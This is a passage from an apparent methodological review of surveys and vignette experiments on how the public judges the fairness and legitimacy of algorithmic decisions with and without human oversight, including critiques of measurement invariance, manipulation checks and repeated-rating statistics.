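Even a valid scale can mislead if it works differently in different groups. Suppose people who read about an AI system interpret "influence the process" as changing the software's settings, while those who read about politicians interpret it as voting. The two groups would then give different answers even if they thought the processes equally legitimate.

Measurement invariance means that survey questions measure an attitude in the same way in every group. Starke and Lünich tested for two kinds across groups that had read different texts. Metric invariance means that each question is equally strongly related to the underlying attitude in every group. Scalar invariance also requires that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answer on average, whichever text they read. Without both, a difference between the groups' averages may come from how each group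 interprets or answers the questions, not from a difference in attitude.

The full set of questions failed the test. Starke and Lünich traced the problem to the statement that people like the participant could voice their opinions. When they let this statement work differently in each group and held the others the same across groups, the model fitted the data well. The comparison of input legitimacy therefore rests on the two remaining statements, about the opportunity to participate and about influence. This is a reasonable repair, but it unfortunately leaves out voice, which is central to the relational account of procedural justice.

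The same question can also mean different things across countries, languages or kinds of participant. A job seeker may read "I accept the decision" as a promise not to complain, while an observer may read it as an opinion about someone else's case. If researchers find that observers are more accepting, they should check that both groups understood the question the same way. To do this, they need to ask more than one question so that they can compare the answers.

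### Fairness, trust and acceptance as substitutes

Many studies do not ask about legitimacy. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. They found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" as if they meant the same thing. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average study, although only about a tenth of the studies focused on it.

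Questions about fairness are a useful substitute for questions about legitimacy. Researchers can ask a rejected applicant "How fair was this decision?", and most people can answer without having political theory explained to them. But a fairness rating would miss the objection that a human overseer has no right to make the final decision.

Acceptability is closer to Suchman's definition if the question is whether an employer or agency may properly use a system. Acceptance, which Biały and colleagues define as willingness to use AI, is a poor guide to legitimacy when people have little choice. For example, a tenant may submit to automated screening because every landlord in town uses it.

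Nearly 60% of the studies in the review were surveys, and only 12.4% were survey experiments. Most of this research therefore records what people think of AI without randomly varying who makes the decision, so it gives only weak evidence about the effect of adding a human.

### How a fairness questionnaire comes together

Turning a list of sensible questions into a validated scale takes a lot of work, as a questionnaire from Bangladesh shows. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) drew four topics from a review of earlier research: whether people notice unfairness, what harm or benefit they see in it, how their judgements vary between settings, and what control they expect to have. They wrote questions around five everyday scenarios about ride-sharing fares, beauty filters, online advertising,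 educational recommendations and AI assistants.

In the ride-sharing scenario, the participant and a friend book the same ride at the same time, but the app charges the participant 320 taka and the friend 250. The participant learns that the app sets prices using personal data such as phone model and previous spending. Participants then say whether they knew that apps do this, whether the pricing is fair, how much harm they feel on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the company should explain its fares.

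Rasel and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 8 to 10 people to check the timing and whether the scenarios were clear, then revised it. They planned to recruit 450 to 500 participants, present every question in Bangla and English side by side, and vary the order of the scenarios. They also included attention checks. They were still collecting data when they published the questionnaire.

These are sensible precautions, and a small pilot can catch confusing wording, but two questions in the published version still ask "How far do you find this?" on a scale from very unfair to very fair. Ten people are also too few for a factor analysis. Rasel and colleagues planned to analyse the full sample using averages, correlations and comparisons between groups and scenarios. They did not plan to estimate the scale's reliability, run a factor analysis or test for measurement invariance. They planned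 to check whether different researchers code the written answers consistently, but this concerns the coding and not the questions.

Without those tests, combining the answers into a fairness score is hard to justify. Knowing that an app personalises its prices is not an opinion about fairness, and someone who wants an explanation of the fare could think it either fair or unfair.

The scenarios would also be difficult to compare because their answer options differ. Participants call the fares "fair" or "unfair", but for the advertising they can also answer "not sure". They rate the fairness of an AI assistant dominated by one culture's values from 1 to 5. If the results suggested that people find advertising fairer than ride-sharing, the different options might be part of the reason. Rasel and colleagues could fix this by repeating a few identically worded questions after every scenario. They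 could then use half of the sample to find out which questions measure the same thing and the other half to check the result.

None of the questions is about human oversight, even though the literature review covers it. To study oversight with this questionnaire, researchers would have to write a second version of each scenario, for example one where a member of staff checks unusual fares, and randomly assign participants to the versions.

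### Opinion polls

The better polls have a big advantage over most of these experiments because they reach something close to a cross-section of the public. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. For each of eight tasks, people said whether they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to AI doing it if a human does a final review, or not open to it. The table shows the percentages for four of the tasks. The rows do not add up to 100 because some people gave none of these answers.

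| Task | AI on its own | AI with a final human review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Analysing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 |

Among those open to AI in some form, 94% wanted a human review for diagnosis, 88% for insurance claims and 67% for translation. This is good evidence that Americans want humans involved, especially when a mistake could be serious. But review can't make AI acceptable to everyone, since for insurance claims more people rejected AI even with a human review than would accept it on that condition.

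But review has no drawbacks in this question. Nobody has to wait longer for a diagnosis or pay a higher premium, and the reviewer never replaces a correct result with a wrong one. So even a person who is only slightly worried about AI has good reason to choose review. Her answer shows that she would like oversight, but not how much she would give up for it.

The question also doesn't describe the reviewer. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk to look at each rejected claim for 90 seconds, and the clerk almost never overturns a rejection. Someone who chose "AI with a final human review" may have pictured a doctor reading the whole file, and might be outraged to learn about the clerk. Her general preference for human review doesn't show whether she sees the insurer's arrangement as legitimate. To find out, researchers would have to describe the arrangement to her and ask whether the insurer may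 properly decide claims this way, or whether a patient should accept the result.

Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pew Research Center found that 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI handling prescription refills, either alone or with human review, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. Upper-income people may be more comfortable with AI, may expect a more careful reviewer, or both.

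Wording can matter even within one survey. Half of the respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis, alone or with human review, but only 30% said they would be comfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable. The questions differ in several ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of mentioning a human. But it suggests that people can be open to an arrangement and still dislike being subject to it themselves.

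*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports on a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026. Unlike Pew, which did not tell people how accurate the AI was, Quinnipiac asked what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. In response, 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on the AI alone.

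Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, sees this as a sign of distrust in AI. A respondent who cares only about accurate results might also give this answer. An AI that is more accurate than a doctor can still miss things a doctor would catch, so she may reasonably expect the two together to do better than either alone. To distinguish between these explanations, the pollsters would have had to specify that adding the human makes the result no more accurate than the AI's alone, or less accurate.

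A Johns Hopkins University poll concerns something closer to a right to deal with a human. Lee (2026), in *Hate AI support?*, a news story for the Florida radio station WDBO, reports that more than 70% of Americans want the option of speaking to a human representative in settings such as medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Support was consistent across party lines and among people who view AI positively, which suggests that the demand is not simply hostility to the technology. Lee does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. The wording would matter because a representative who can explain why a benefit was refused may not be able to reverse the decision. People may also want the option without using it, or without thinking a decision illegitimate when the option is missing.

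Other questions make human control look much less popular. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% of people would allow AI to assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would allow it to assist with parole decisions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, job seekers were much more likely to choose a system if a human decided on the AI's suggestions. The results are compatible because those job seekers had to choose between two hiring systems that both used AI. A person can strongly prefer the one with a human in charge and still think that an employer should use neither.

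Pollsters can make their questions more demanding by presenting the case against a proposal. In 2025, researchers for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* briefed 1,202 American adults on several proposals and gave them arguments for and against each one. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material. One proposal would require AI programs that make life-changing decisions, in areas such as hiring and welfare, to pass a government test. The University of Maryland, which runs the programme, reports that 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation.

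A survey on human review could tell people about the delays, the cost and reviewers' mistakes before asking whether they still want it. Their answers would measure demand better, but would still be about a general policy, not a particular reviewer.

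## What participants are told about the human

An experiment can describe the reviewer in detail, which opinion polls seldom do, but its result then applies only to the reviewer described. Researchers have used "human oversight" for both a police officer who analyses every case and a bank employee who never sees most cases. It helps to check what participants read before comparing the results.

### What the human does

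Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied how much work the human does. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person to read about one of four procedures for making official decisions. Participants read about their procedure in three settings: police ordering weapons searches in part of a city, a board deciding school admissions, and an immigration officer matching refugees with places to live. They did not learn the result of any decision, and rated the procedure's fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

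Every version of the policing story begins with a senior officer collecting information on earlier assaults. In the human version, the officer analyses this information in depth and decides whether to order searches. In the algorithm version, a computer algorithm does the analysis and orders the searches, and the officer cannot override it.

The other two versions combine the algorithm with an officer who has the final say. In the high-involvement version, the algorithm presents its assessment, but the officer always analyses the material in depth as well. In the low-involvement version, the decision usually rests on the algorithm's assessment alone, and the officer analyses the material only in some cases. The table shows the average fairness ratings.

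| Version | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm and human, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm and human, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across the three settings, the high-involvement version scored significantly higher than each of the others. The official has the same power to decide in the high- and low-involvement versions, so the 0.36-point gap between them comes from the official's extra work. The low-involvement version scored only 0.20 points above the algorithm alone, even though it gives the official the final say and some analysis to do. Participants seem to have cared less about formal authority than about whether someone examined each case.

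The high-involvement version is also the only one that guarantees two in-depth analyses, so participants may have favoured it for the second opinion, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which two officers or two algorithms analyse the material independently.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people see low human involvement as just as fair as a human deciding alone. The overall difference was 0.05 points and not statistically significant. But by their calculation, a difference must be at least 0.27 points for a comparison of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and larger still under a stricter significance threshold. The overall figure also averages out differences between settings. Low involvement scored 0.29 points below the human version in school admissions, a significant difference, and 0.23 points above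 it in policing, which was not significant. A school authority that relied on the overall result could underestimate objections to low human involvement in admissions.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested a more limited kind of oversight. Their 267 participants, recruited on Prolific, read about Kim, whose bank had rejected a loan application. In the version without oversight, an AI system evaluates every application and the applicant gets the result by email. In the version with oversight, the bank calls its process "hybrid". If the AI is highly confident, the applicant still gets its decision by email. A human looks at the application and makes the final decision only when the AI's confidence is low.

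The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the rejection, whether Kim could appeal (and in which of two ways), and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. This gave 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions, and each participant read one. Participants then answered seven questions about procedural fairness, including consistency, bias and the chance to correct a wrong decision. Yurrita and colleagues averaged the answers on a scale from −3 to 3.

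Oversight made almost no difference to the average rating (p = 0.95). Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 7.4 times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which they count as moderate evidence of no effect. The possibility of an appeal clearly raised the ratings and accounted for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

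The wording may have contributed to this contrast. Participants who read about oversight never learned whether a human had seen Kim's application, and nobody had if the AI was confident. The appeal texts described Kim's own decision to appeal and what would happen next, while the comparison group read that Kim had no option to request a review. For oversight, the experiment only compared a possible human overseer with no overseer.

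Participants also gave higher fairness ratings when Kim could appeal. The effect was by far the largest on the question about correctability, which in this scale means having a way to appeal, so participants were partly confirming what they had just read. They were less convinced that an appeal gave Kim a real say. Ratings of Kim's voice in the process averaged −1.84 without an appeal, and −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal.

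Participants may also have had mixed feelings about oversight that the averages don't show. In unplanned analyses, they saw the process with a human as slightly less consistent and slightly more open to bias. Yet 75 of the 267 participants, from groups both with and without oversight, wrote in their comments that they wanted more human involvement. Thirteen of those who had read about the overseer wanted a human to make the final decision every time.

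The loan result is consistent with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that a low-involvement official raised the algorithm's rating by 0.20 points. They put the standard deviation of the ratings at about 1.55, so the effect was about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The loan experiment had about 133 in each group, with and without oversight. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation either side of zero, which includes 0.13. The Bayes factor is good evidence against a large effect of this kind of overseer, but much weaker evidence against a tiny one.

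In a later experiment, the human had more to do. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) told 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In the automated version, the AI evaluates a reported property and its output determines whether the owner gets a warning letter. In the hybrid version, the AI only screens the property, and a civil servant evaluates its output and uses their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter.

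Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity. Involving a civil servant made a large difference to the first two, accounting for about 32% of the variation in ability ratings and 18% in benevolence ratings. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 without a civil servant to −0.49 with one, which is still negative on the scale of −3 to 3.

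Yurrita and colleagues point out that the overseer's role differed between earlier studies. In the loan experiment, and in a 2020 study by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, the human supervised a system that made the decisions, and neither study found that supervision made the process seem fairer. In a 2021 study by Nagtegaal, the system advised a human who made the decision, and this sometimes raised ratings of procedural fairness. The rental experiment also used an advisory system. People may therefore value a human who decides but not one who supervises, though these studies don't establish this.

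That conclusion would be premature. In the 2020 study the human supervised every decision, so infrequent oversight cannot explain its result. But the studies also differed in subject, participants and wording. The rental experiment's clearest results concern the decision-maker's qualities, and none of its seven preregistered hypotheses directly tested whether the civil servant made the process seem fairer. A further analysis suggests that the civil servant made it seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and more honest. A better test of the role would keep the same city, system and civil servant, and vary only whether the civil servant makes each decision or can stop the system's decision before it takes effect.

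### Who the human is

People may not see two overseers with the same powers as equally legitimate. The content moderation experiment by Pan and colleagues shows how much perceived legitimacy can depend on who the human is, although none of its human moderators worked with an algorithm. Legitimacy scores could differ by up to 20 points. The table gives the estimated differences between the processes.

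| Comparison | Difference in legitimacy score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel above algorithm | 1.81 | Yes |
| Expert panel above jury of users | 1.68 | Yes |
| Expert panel above paid contractor | 1.02 | No |
| Paid contractor above algorithm | 0.78 | No |
| Jury of users above algorithm | 0.13 | No |

The researchers would have found a clear advantage for humans if they had compared the algorithm only with experts, but no significant advantage if they had compared it only with contractors. The gap between the experts and the jury was nearly as large as the one between the experts and the algorithm.

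Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best because it represents the users, as a theory that stresses input legitimacy would also suggest. But participants worried that jurors would apply their own views (30% mentioned this) or that nobody would vet them properly (26%). A quarter of participants credited the experts with training and knowledge, although they were told very little about the experts' expertise, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Only 8% of those who called the panel the most impartial process mentioned its independence from Facebook.

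About a quarter of participants thought contractors would carry out the company's agenda, and a similar share thought contractors would follow their own. When asked which of the four processes was most impartial, 51% of participants chose the algorithm and 9% chose the contractor. Putting a contractor in charge of the algorithm could make it seem more biased to people who think this way.

The experiment can't show which feature of the panel people valued. An expert panel differs from a contractor in training, relationship with the company and the number of people deciding. The number may matter, since 42% of participants said in some form that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. Researchers could separate these features by comparing one expert with several, and several experts with several contractors.

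In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, a human deciding alone scored 0.45 points above the algorithm in school admissions and 0.29 points above it in refugee matching, but only 0.01 points above it in policing. The identity of the human may also explain this difference. The researchers suggest that participants had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

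The settings differ in other ways too. Being searched in the street is unlike being turned down by a school, and a board makes the school decision while one officer makes the others. If dislike of searches explained the human's lower score in policing, the algorithm should also have scored much lower there than in school admissions. It scored only 0.20 points lower, whereas the human scored 0.64 points lower. Most of the human's drop therefore seems to concern the human decision-maker, though the experiment can't show whether people distrusted the police or preferred a board to a single official.

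A 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, more directly varied what participants learned about the human. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when they saw a picture suggesting that black people were underrepresented in the city's police department. If a study describes the overseer only as "a human", participants with different experiences of officials may imagine very different people.

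In appeals, who reviews a decision may matter less than what the review involves. According to Yurrita and colleagues, a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues asked participants to trade off features of an appeal. Participants prioritized the type of review and how long it took over who carried it out. They also thought an appeal was fairer if the person affected could submit new information, because this gave that person a voice.

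The two appeals in the loan experiment allow a similar comparison. In one, Kim could object to the decision and add information, and the same system would reconsider the application. In the other, a human who had not been involved would make a completely new decision, but using only the information Kim had already provided. The two appeals did not differ significantly in procedural fairness (p = 0.45). For participants who had read that the original process was fully automated, the first appeal involved no human at any stage.

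People may still care about having a human reviewer despite this result. The first appeal let applicants speak but involved no new human, while the second brought in a new human without giving applicants a chance to speak. If participants valued both features, the effects could have cancelled out. In an unplanned analysis, participants rated the appeal to a new human as more ethical. The experiment did not include an appeal in which a human listens to the applicant, which is probably what many applicants would want.

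### What the human is compared with

Suppose a participant rates a recruiter working with AI at 5 out of 7. Researchers need to compare this rating with another to learn anything about oversight. Comparing it with the rating for AI deciding alone shows the effect of adding a human, while comparing it with the rating for a recruiter deciding alone shows the effect of adding AI. One effect can be positive and the other negative.

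Hermstrüwer and Langenbach included both comparisons. The table shows the differences between their average ratings.

| Change | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highly involved human to the algorithm | +0.52 | +0.59 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| Adding the algorithm to a human who stays highly involved | +0.51 | +0.14 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Adding a barely involved human to the algorithm | +0.24 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
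| Adding the algorithm to a human who becomes barely involved | +0.23 | −0.29 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

In school admissions, the low-involvement arrangement scored 0.16 points above the algorithm alone but 0.29 points below the admissions board alone. A software company could cite the first figure as evidence that its product with "human oversight" improves fairness, and parents could cite the second as evidence that it reduces fairness. The second figure is the relevant one if the school's board currently makes the decisions, while the first would matter to a school that had already automated admissions and was considering bringing people back.

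Adding a highly involved human had a similar benefit in all three settings (0.52 to 0.59 points). The benefit of adding the algorithm to such a human varied much more. It was largest in policing, where the human alone was least popular, and was not significant in school admissions. People may have welcomed the algorithm as a check on the police.

The EU budget experiment by Starke and Lünich compared a hybrid with both humans alone and AI alone, and the hybrid did better only against AI alone. Other studies make only one of these comparisons. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a 2018 study by Simmons in which 600 participants judged bail decisions made by a judge with or without help from a "computer program". Simmons found no difference in perceived fairness. This is evidence that adding software to a judge did little harm, but it doesn't show whether adding a judge to software would help,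 because nobody in that comparison read about software deciding alone.

Many more studies compare a human alone with an algorithm alone, with mixed results. Several studies of court cases found that people preferred a human judge, but students in a 2020 study by Marcinkowski and colleagues rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee. We can't predict from these results how people will judge a combination of the two. In the experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, the high-involvement version scored 5.20, well above both the human and the algorithm, whose scores had a midpoint of about 4.77.

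The wording of the comparison also matters. In the policing story, participants who read about the algorithm deciding alone also read that the officer had no discretion, which draws attention to a person who is present but cannot help. If the text had said only that an algorithm decides, participants might have given higher ratings, and the benefit of adding a human would then have looked smaller.

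Results can also depend on whether participants see the alternative. Yurrita and colleagues report that in Nagtegaal's study, people preferred the hybrid to a human deciding alone for complex tasks, but only when the same participants judged both, not when separate groups judged each. Participants who see only one procedure can't see how it differs from the other, so they have to judge it against whatever they imagine to be normal. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened the effect of oversight in their loan experiment, where each participant read only one version.

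Which design is better depends on whose judgment a study is meant to capture. A rejected loan applicant usually knows only the procedure that the bank used, so showing each group of participants a single procedure comes closer to her situation. A voter or a journalist may well compare the new system with the old one, so for them it is more realistic to show each participant both.

### What people assume about the human

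When participants read that a human reviews a decision, they may also expect accuracy, accountability or a hearing, even if the text mentions none of these. If the version with a reviewer gets a higher rating, researchers know that the description raised the rating, but not which of these expectations was responsible.

Random assignment does not solve the problem, because participants form the extra beliefs as they read. The effect is confounded, meaning that its possible causes vary together and the experiment can't separate them.

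If the company later publishes figures showing that its reviewer almost never changes a decision, applicants who assumed she catches mistakes may stop approving of her. Those who mainly wanted a named person to be responsible might be less bothered.

People can bring many beliefs to a short description. Before their rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers. The researchers showed them a fictional news story about AI that helps city employees investigate illegal rentals, and a summary of how a real proposed system would work. Although the researchers did not ask directly about ability, benevolence or integrity, eight people said that civil servants could correct the AI's errors, and eight said that civil servants would be willing to understand the "shades" of a case. Six thought that an AI system could not consider context or let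 an owner argue back. Some also expected politeness or commitment.

These expectations are reasonable, but a city's civil servants could meet none of them. For example, an official who works through a list of flagged addresses may never speak to an owner.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants after each story to rate how accurate they thought the risk or success estimate was, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.20 with high human involvement, 5.01 with low human involvement, 4.90 for the human alone and 4.83 for the algorithm alone. Participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the human, and that the two working closely together were more accurate than either alone.

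The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief:

effect through accuracy = effect of the version on perceived accuracy × change in fairness for each extra point of perceived accuracy

Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of perceived accuracy goes with 0.6 extra points of fairness. The high-involvement version scored 0.30 points above the human version on accuracy, so accuracy would explain 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 points of the 0.31-point fairness gap between them. The human and the algorithm differed by only 0.07 points on accuracy, so accuracy would explain 0.07 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04 points of their 0.25-point fairness gap.

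The actual analysis showed the same pattern. Perceived accuracy accounted for a considerable part of the advantage of high human involvement over a human deciding alone, but it did not account for the algorithm's disadvantage against the human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people dislike purely algorithmic decisions for reasons other than expected mistakes.

The second part of this conclusion is better supported than the first. If people think that a human and an algorithm are about equally accurate, perceived accuracy can't explain much of the difference in fairness ratings. The first part, that perceived accuracy explains the appeal of high involvement, assumes that believing a procedure is accurate makes people think it is fair. The researchers randomised the versions but could not randomise beliefs about accuracy, so the influence could also run the other way. Participants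 rated fairness first, and someone who had just called a procedure fair may have called it accurate to be consistent.

To find out which beliefs affect perceived legitimacy, researchers have to vary what they tell participants. Some state the system's error rate, as in conjoint experiments that set oversight against accuracy. They can also state whether the reviewer will speak to the applicant and who is responsible for a wrong decision. A simple design would have four versions, with or without a reviewer and with or without a chance for the applicant to be heard. If adding a reviewer increases perceived legitimacy only when the applicant can speak to her, participants in studies that don't mention a hearing were probably assuming there would be one.

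Participants may not believe what a study tells them. Someone told that the software is wrong in 10% of cases with or without a reviewer may still suspect that the reviewer catches some mistakes. Telling participants one fact also leaves their other beliefs free to vary, and a text that covered all of them would be so long that many participants would skim it.

Some researchers leave the description vague on purpose. Pan and colleagues kept theirs short so that participants' existing attitudes would show, and because real content moderation is opaque to users. A vague description is useful for testing how people respond to the phrase "reviewed by our staff" at the bottom of a rejection email, since that may be all they ever learn about the review. It is poorly suited to testing how people would judge a particular reviewer, so a company that intends to publish what its reviewers do should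 include those facts in the experiment.

### Checking what participants noticed

Researchers can include a manipulation check, which asks participants whether they noticed the feature the experiment varied. Starke and Lünich, for example, asked participants how automated each process was. The check matters most when a description of human oversight has no effect.

Yurrita and colleagues report a manipulation check only for the stakes in their loan experiment. Participants rated the stakes at 1.70 for a home loan and 0.38 for a holiday loan, on a scale from −3 to 3, so they did notice the difference. The experiment also had two attention checks, one asking about the purpose of Kim's loan and one telling participants to select a particular answer. A participant could pass all of these checks without noticing that a human sometimes reviews applications.

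That leaves some doubt about the null result for oversight. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may sort decision-makers into "human" and "not human", and that they saw the hybrid as not human because the AI made the first prediction. This is plausible, given how automated the hybrid seemed to participants in the EU budget experiment. One question asking participants who had decided on Kim's loan would have tested it.

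Pan and colleagues used a stricter check, asking participants to repeat details of the moderation process and its outcome and removing everyone who failed. This makes it unlikely that the remaining participants confused the expert panel with the algorithm. In their rental experiment, Yurrita and colleagues tried to prevent misunderstandings by testing the descriptions on 12 specialists in human-computer interaction and showing participants a diagram and a worked example of the procedure.

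Removing people who fail a check can distort the result if failing depends on which version they read. Suppose an experiment has 100 people in each group, and 20 in each skim the text. The skimmers all answer no when asked whether a human was involved. The researchers remove the skimmers from the group whose text mentions a human reviewer, because their answer is wrong, but keep those in the other group, where the same answer happens to be right.

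Now suppose that careful readers rate the decision at 4 and skimmers at 6, whichever version they read. The group with a reviewer averages 4.0, because only its 80 careful readers remain. The other group still includes its skimmers and averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. The reviewer appears to have lowered the rating by 0.4 points, although she had no effect on anyone's rating.

Researchers can avoid this by checking attention before participants read the description, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did. Their check excluded 363 people before they had seen any of the stories, so the exclusions could not depend on the version. The problem is also smaller in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, because each participant judged all four processes, so excluding someone removed their answers about all four.

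A perfect score on a manipulation check shows that participants noticed the human, but they may still have assumed other differences between the conditions. For example, a participant can correctly report that a civil servant made the decision and also believe that the civil servant phoned the owner first, though nothing in the text suggests it.

Researchers can test for such beliefs by asking participants how often the reviewer would change a decision, whether the applicant would get a hearing, and who would answer for a mistake. If the groups give nearly the same answers about hearings, hearings probably do not explain the difference in perceived legitimacy. If the answers differ, hearings are a possible explanation, and researchers can test it in the next experiment by varying whether the applicant gets one.

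Participants who are asked about their beliefs after rating legitimacy may adjust those beliefs to justify the rating, but asking beforehand may make them think about hearings and mistakes they wouldn't otherwise have considered. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking a separate sample that never gives a legitimacy rating. Wuttke and colleagues similarly used a pre-test to see whether their stories changed people's views on challenging state decisions.

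A separate sample still answers only the questions that researchers thought to ask, but open-ended questions can reveal beliefs they did not anticipate. In the loan experiment, 47 of the 267 participants wrote that a process without humans could be quick, and many counted speed as part of what made it fair. The seven questions on procedural fairness did not mention speed. These participants may have assumed that an overseer would make Kim wait longer for an answer, and counted that against the overseer.

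## Vignette experiments: how much an overseer changes ratings

Many researchers use factorial vignette experiments to estimate how much an overseer adds to perceived legitimacy. In these experiments, a computer randomly assembles each story from interchangeable parts, so researchers can compare the effect of an overseer with the effect of, for example, more mistakes.

### How a factorial vignette works

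Waldman and Martin used this method to study decisions by American public bodies. They chose the features to vary, called factors, and the versions of each, called levels. Their vignettes about algorithms had four factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which potholes to repair, which schools get state funds, where police patrol, which services a patient gets from public health insurance, who gets parole |
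| Data | Gathered for this decision, or taken from people's online browsing |
| Errors | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of decisions wrong |
| Governance | A human overseer, a notice telling citizens that a computer program decides, or neither |

This gives 5 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 150 possible vignettes. For each vignette shown, a computer picked a random level of every factor and inserted it into a fixed text. A participant might read that a program uses data gathered by the parole board to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, that the wrong prisoner stays in prison 40% of the time, and that the organisation tells citizens about the program. The next might be about potholes, with an overseer and a 10% error rate.

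Each participant rated 30 vignettes in about ten minutes. They used a slider that ran from −100 to +100 but did not show the numbers. In all, 294 people gave 8,820 ratings of vignettes about algorithms. Another 305 people rated vignettes in which "a group of individuals" made the decisions. These vignettes had the same decisions, data and error rates, but the governance did not vary.

Because the computer chose each level independently, the vignettes with an overseer had about the same mix of decisions, data and error rates as those without one. Researchers can therefore compare the average ratings directly. They can also use a regression, which estimates the effects of all the factors together and adjusts for chance differences in the mix. Waldman and Martin's estimates for algorithms amount to this equation:

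rating = baseline + 11.08 × overseer − 23.02 × neither − 10.80 × error steps − 8.33 × browsing data + effect of the type of decision

"Overseer" equals 1 if the vignette mentions an overseer, and "neither" equals 1 if it mentions neither an overseer nor a notice. Both equal 0 if there is a notice. The error steps run from 1 (10% of decisions wrong) to 5 (50% wrong). If an agency replaced its notice with an overseer while its error rate rose from 20% to 30%, the predicted rating would barely change (11.08 − 10.80 = 0.28 points).

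### Allowing for repeated ratings

Researchers learn less from 30 ratings by one person than from one rating by each of 30 people. Someone who finds most official decisions legitimate will keep giving high ratings, so her later ratings add little information. The intra-class correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) reports an ICC of 0.45 to 0.51 in a German vignette experiment.

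If a single rating has a variance of 1, the average of n ratings by the same person has a variance of:

ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ n

With an ICC of 0.5 and 30 ratings, the variance of one person's average rating is 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 30, or about 0.52. The average of two ratings from two different people has a variance of 0.50. One person's 30 ratings therefore give a slightly less precise estimate of the public's average view than one rating from each of two people. Researchers who treated the 30 ratings as independent would make the standard error of the average, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, about four times too small.

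The problem is most serious when separate groups rate different things, as with the human and algorithmic decisions. It matters less for the effect of an overseer, because each participant rated vignettes with and without one, and a generous participant rates both higher. But people may also differ in how much they value an overseer. Researchers can allow for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people's baselines, and if necessary the effects themselves, vary. Or they can use clustered standard errors, which treat each person's ratings as one unit.

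Waldman and Martin report p-values but no standard errors. A rough calculation suggests the overseer's effect would remain statistically significant after the correction. The calculation assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, and that the overseer's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. With about ten vignettes of each kind per person, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the 95% confidence interval about 8 to 14 points.

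### An overseer against more mistakes

The table shows the average ratings in Waldman and Martin's experiment.

| Who decides, and under what governance | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Algorithm with a human overseer | 8.94 |
| Algorithm with a notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Algorithm with neither | −26.39 |
| Humans | −8.72 |

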